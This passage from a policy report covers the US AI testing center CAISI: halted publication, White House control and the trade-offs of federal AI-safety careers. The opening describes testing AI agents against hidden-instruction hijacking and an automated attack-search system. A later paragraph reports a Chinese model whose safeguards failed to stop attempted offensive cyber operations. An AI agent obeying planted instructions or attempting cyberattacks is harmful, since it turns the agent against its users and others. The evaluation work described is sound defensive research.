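Some of the work was technically ambitious. To test whether attackers could hijack AI agents with hidden instructions, the center built a replica of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that searches for successful attacks by repeatedly varying them and keeping the most effective. The results suggested that leading Chinese models were more vulnerable than American ones. A request for views on the security of AI agents drew about 400 submissions.

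The evidence on hiring is weaker. In the same presentation, NIST asked its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. The agency evidently wanted more technical staff that spring, but the question doesn't show how many people it hired or kept.

### Who decides what the public sees

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It asked companies to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

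The same article reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the article, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. The reported motive was concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would continue testing models internally.

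The halt was not complete at first. NIST's page for the center lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. In July the center and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But by 8 November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

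Members of both parties objected. On 26 June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible", arguing that open results help other researchers and warn American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026) wrote to Lutnick on 13 August about the blocked reports and asked why the center had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also cited reports that its latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered censorship and propaganda.

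Security is a serious reason for keeping some results private. A detailed account of how well a model finds software flaws could help an attacker choose tools, and the center already shared many results with companies in confidence. A short pause while agencies set up a new process would be unremarkable, but this one was still in force five months later. Security also does little to explain the missing findings on censorship, since knowing which political questions a Chinese chatbot avoids doesn't help a hacker. The administration's own AI Action Plan had called for that research and for publishing it "as appropriate".

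There is therefore strong evidence that political officials controlled whether findings were published, but nobody has reported that they changed a test's results. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press feared that this could happen, particularly to spare the technology industry embarrassment. The difference between withholding and altering results matters a great deal to a scientist, because accurate results that only officials see can still affect a decision, while altered results mislead everyone who relies on them. Outsiders will find it harder to tell which has happened if the center publishes nothing.

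The White House has been similarly guarded about the rules for testing. It finished its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

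### Closer to the White House

In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from The Information, also reported that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. That puts the invitation in about April, the month of Burns's removal and two months before Cairncross helped stop publication, so White House influence over the center was well established before the planned move.

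As of November, the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Formally, the center is still part of Commerce, with NIST's director as its acting head. Employees may find it hard to tell who has the final say on a disputed result.

There is a reasonable case for the move. A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce and said the center's leadership needed to be closer to the people making AI decisions. Under the June order, the government may have only 30 days with a model before its release, and a warning that has to pass through NIST and Commerce could arrive too late. Johnson wrote in July that the White House had already made the center one of its main ways of judging which new models are significantly more dangerous.

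Supporters also hope this closeness will bring more money, which the center badly needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and about half a percent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST. OpenAI has also pressed policymakers to give the center more money and support, but so far its funding has not increased.

Influence that depends on access to powerful people can disappear when those people leave. For eight months Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, coordinated the departments working on AI policy. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the gap after staff upheavals at the White House. In October the President gave the job of coordinating AI policy to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, which added another senior official with a claim on the center's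 work. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has proposed a law that would make the center a permanent unit of NIST.

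## Should someone who cares about AI safety take or keep a federal job?

Advisers who specialize in AI careers still recommend federal policy work to people suited to it. Their advice has changed less than the jobs have, and some of it is still based on the assumption that a career official can expect to outlast a president.

### What the advisers say

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers addressing large global problems, answered this question early in President Trump's second term. A reader with almost four years in federal AI policy asked whether to stay, move to the Department of Agriculture or leave government for the next four years. The adviser replied in *Ask a career advisor* that staying "could be worth it", because the government had few people who understood AI's risks and might soon have fewer. The adviser also expected "some gradual stabilisation". That forecast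 looks poor now. The federal civilian workforce shrank by about 10 percent in 2025, according to American University's *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce* (2026), and the first jobs entered Schedule Policy/Career in June 2026.

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, published in November 2025 and since updated, describes where in government people can have the most influence. It recommends the Office of Management and Budget, among other White House offices, and uses the Bureau of Industry and Security as an example of an office with real legal power. The schedule later heavily affected both offices, probably because it targets the same influential jobs that the guide steers people toward.

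80,000 Hours' 2026 career review, *AI policy in the US government*, still rates the path as "Recommended". It lists low job security, long hours and high turnover among the drawbacks. It generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. That objection is weaker for a technical specialist who would be testing models from the first week. The review doesn't discuss Schedule Policy/Career, so readers have to account for it themselves.

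The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government, was more enthusiastic. Its *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from June 2026, described the next six months as possibly among the best times to join, but those months are nearly over. Horizon also runs Emerging Tech Policy Careers, a website of guides to federal agencies, and says some of the guides are a little out of date. The audio versions, *US Federal Agency Profiles*, date from March 2024 to April 2025, before the rule that created the new schedule.

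People who have worked in government give a darker picture. We the Builders, a group of federal technologists, describes colleagues still in government as exhausted and facing retaliation, and reports requests for unethical work. One former employee said good results are hard to achieve under any administration, but "this year has been different." These accounts come from technologists in general, not AI testers, and unhappy people have more reason to contribute them. Still, they suggest keeping a federal job can itself be a problem.

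### The case for going in

The shortage of experts is the best-supported argument for taking or keeping a federal job. Horizon says that some agencies with important duties under the President's June directives on AI security have at most a handful of full-time AI staff, so one more specialist can noticeably expand what an office does. Horizon has an interest in making this argument because it recruits for its own fellowships, but people with other interests agree. Mahmood (2026), in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules make it hard for the government to compete with industry for AI talent. Scarce expertise doesn't guarantee influence, though, since the testing body already had capable specialists when officials told it to stop publishing.

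Federal staff also decide how a policy works in practice. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security decides which items need export controls and where they may go. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these powers to restrict foreign access to a particular AI model, and an analyst who understood such models could have affected that decision directly. 80,000 Hours illustrates the same point with the opioid laws of 2016 and 2018, which dealt mainly with prescription drugs while illegal fentanyl kept deaths rising through 2022. That example shows that a law can miss a changing threat, but it is weaker evidence that better-informed officials would have solved the problem, since they would have been working under the same laws.

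Timing also matters, because policy can change very quickly after a crisis, and the people who already have expertise and contacts benefit most. The 80,000 Hours guide points out that long-time biosecurity specialists quickly became trusted advisers during COVID-19. But it is hard to predict which office will matter. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy until spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks on banks and the department took a leading role. The chance of sudden openings like this is a good reason to be somewhere in or near government with knowledge that several offices could use, but a weaker reason to keep one particular job.

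### The case against

The risk of dismissal varies a great deal between offices. Northeastern Law Magazine's *Uncle Sam Wants New Lawyers. Is The Feeling Mutual?* notes that the executive branch is less a single institution than a network of hundreds of agencies. Firings in one department are therefore fairly weak evidence about the risk at a laboratory in another.

Officials can also redirect or withhold the work, as they did at the testing body. This matters more to someone who hopes to inform outside researchers than to someone who mainly wants officials to hear about a dangerous model before its release.

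A more uncomfortable objection is that safety specialists may lend credibility to weak oversight. 80,000 Hours warns that people in these jobs can give the impression that someone is managing the risks when no one is. The objection applies mostly to well-known people in visible posts. A junior engineer adds little to an agency's reputation. If safety-minded engineers stay away, the agency can still tell the public that it tests AI models, even though the tests are worse. For a prominent researcher, the objection is serious enough to justify deciding in advance when to resign.

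The last worry is being tied to one party. Career jobs are formally nonpartisan, so the risk should be lower than in Congress or in political appointments, where people almost always have to choose a party. A record of working for this administration could still count against someone under the next one, though it could also lead to other jobs. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Launchpad* that demand for technology policy staff on the political right has grown, while universities still produce far more of them on the left.

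### Two risks that need different precautions

An employee can lose the job, or keep it and find that the work no longer does any good. Most discussion of Schedule Policy/Career is about job loss, and legal protection mainly helps with that risk.

| Precaution | Against losing the job | Against keeping it without being able to do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a post outside the schedule | Gives appeal rights once the trial period ends | Little help, since managers can still reassign staff or withhold results |
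| Choose a permanent post over a term | Removes the end date | None |
| Save at least six months' expenses | Pays for a job search | Makes it possible to resign |
| Keep skills that other employers want | Shortens the search | Makes resigning cheaper |
| Ask who approves publication | None | Reveals the problem before the employee accepts |
| Arrange a right to return to an old job | Provides somewhere to go | Allows an early exit |

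Savings and transferable skills help with both risks, so they probably matter more than any single term in the job offer. But six months of savings won't cover a legal fight as long as fired prosecutor Maurene Comey's.

### A worked example with three offers

Suppose an AI specialist plans to spend three years in government and has three offers.

- **A permanent technical post at the testing body.** A February advertisement, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), gave a salary of $121,785 to $197,200 for work of this kind.
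- **A senior export-control post at Commerce** that is in Schedule Policy/Career.
- **A two-year fellowship.** Horizon's pays $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year, according to Rutgers University.

The yearly chances of forced exit in the table below are invented to show how the arithmetic works. The export-control post has two rows because nobody can yet know how aggressively the administration will use its new power. The federal workforce fell by 10 percent in 2025, but that figure includes people who left voluntarily, so it isn't a dismissal rate.

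At a 5 percent yearly risk, the chance of lasting three years is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. The average number of full years served is the sum of the chances of completing each year, 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86, or about 2.7.

| Offer | Assumed yearly chance of forced exit | Odds of lasting three years | Average full years served, out of three | Extra usefulness per year needed to match the technical post |
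|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical post | 5% | 86% | 2.7 | – |
| Export-control post | 15% | 61% | 2.2 | 24% |
| Export-control post, pessimistic case | 30% | 34% | 1.5 | 77% |
| Two-year fellowship | 5% | None, as it ends after two | 1.9 | 46% |

At a 15 percent risk, the export-control post has to be about a quarter more useful per year than the technical one. A difference that size is plausible, because two jobs this different could easily differ in usefulness by a factor of two. At a 30 percent risk, the post has to be about three-quarters more useful, and a candidate should have specific reasons before believing that it is.

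These figures assign no value to the time after an exit, which is too harsh. If the specialist could quickly find outside work half as useful as the technical post, the required margins would halve, to about 12, 38 and 23 percent. Counting later work helps the case for the fellowship most, because the fellow knows the end date and can plan for it. Over 90 percent of Horizon's alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon selects strong candidates, so the program doesn't account for all of this success, but a fellow who found an equally useful job for the third year would need almost no extra margin.

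The estimate changes more if the specialist keeps the technical post but officials withhold the test results. If that halves the value of the work, the total over three years falls from 2.7 useful years to less than 1.4, below even the pessimistic case for an export-control post whose work officials leave alone. A candidate for a testing job should therefore probably spend more effort finding out what happens to test results than estimating the odds of dismissal. The 5 percent figure is too low for a new recruit in a trial period or for anyone whose term runs out within the three years.

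A current employee who has finished the trial period and isn't in the schedule has protection that a new recruit lacks, and would probably have to earn it again after leaving and coming back. Resigning also normally means giving up severance pay. Both facts favor staying while the work is still useful and looking for the next job in the meantime.

### What to settle before accepting

Candidates should get answers to these questions in writing from the agency's personnel office:

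- **Schedule.** What is the number of the position description, and is it on the President's list? Has the agency asked to add it?
- **Grade.** Would a promotion to GS-15 lead to a listed position?
- **Term.** Is the appointment permanent? If it isn't, when does it end, and how often has the office renewed similar ones?
- **Trial period.** How long is it, and who has to certify that the employee should stay?
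- **Results.** Who approves publication, and what has the office published in the past six months?

Answers about the schedule need checking, because OPM's own documents conflict. An OPM information sheet describes these posts as at-will "unless you have completed your probationary or trial period", but under OPM's final rule, completing a trial period gives no protection in a listed post. A separate OPM briefing explains that agencies generally can't start new student loan repayment or retention agreements for positions already in the schedule, so anyone expecting a promotion into one should ask about these agreements first.

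A candidate's past can rule out some federal jobs long before an offer. 80,000 Hours warns that donating to one party effectively ties a person to it for many roles, and that even joining a partisan student group can matter for heavily vetted jobs. Larger donations to federal candidates are public records. A past employer can also count against a candidate, as Collin Burns's removal from the testing body suggests, and is harder to do anything about. A candidate who recently worked at an AI company in dispute with the White House should ask, before accepting, whether senior officials know about that job and have approved the appointment.

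Employees should also keep a private record of their achievements that contains nothing confidential. Horizon advises interns to save copies of their best work for job applications, but employees who test AI models often can't, because companies share information with the government in confidence. General skills, such as designing evaluations or writing clear policy memos, are easier to show to another employer.

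### Other ways in

The government now promotes short stays. In Axios' *Trump's OPM director* (2025), OPM's director, Scott Kupor, called stability a "terrible way to attract" federal workers, and he told Fortune (2026) that he wanted more people from the private sector to spend a couple of years in government. OPM's US Tech Force aims to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*. Losing long-term protection matters less to someone who never wanted a 30-year federal career.

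**Fellowships** last about as long and come with outside support. Horizon funds its fellows for one or two years in agencies, Congress or think tanks, and provides training and mentors. It also launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for executive branch offices, with a deadline of 22 July 2026, according to Opportunity Desk. A fellow in an agency could still have their work suppressed or redirected.

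**Temporary assignments** suit people who already have a job they like. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or an eligible nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension of two more. The employee can stay on the home institution's payroll and return afterward. This is probably the best protection against both risks, but it requires an employer willing to hold the job open.

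**Congress** is outside the President's control, and good staff can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years. The jobs are still insecure, because they depend on elections and on one member's goodwill. Entry-level pay is low, staff often work more than 60 hours a week, and nearly every job requires choosing a party. Committee staff usually have more influence over AI laws than staff in a member's personal office.

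**State governments** hire more readily than the federal government and often act faster. California and New York have both passed laws requiring leading AI developers to be more open about safety. But Congress could override such laws, and a December 2025 executive order aimed to weaken state AI regulation through lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. Some legislative jobs also last only one session.

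**Contractors and research organizations** such as RAND do technical and policy work for federal agencies from outside government. 80,000 Hours notes that many people move between these organizations and government, often when their party is out of power. Schedule Policy/Career doesn't apply to contractors' staff. But an agency that loses its budget can stop paying its contractors, and experts outside government have to persuade officials to use their findings.
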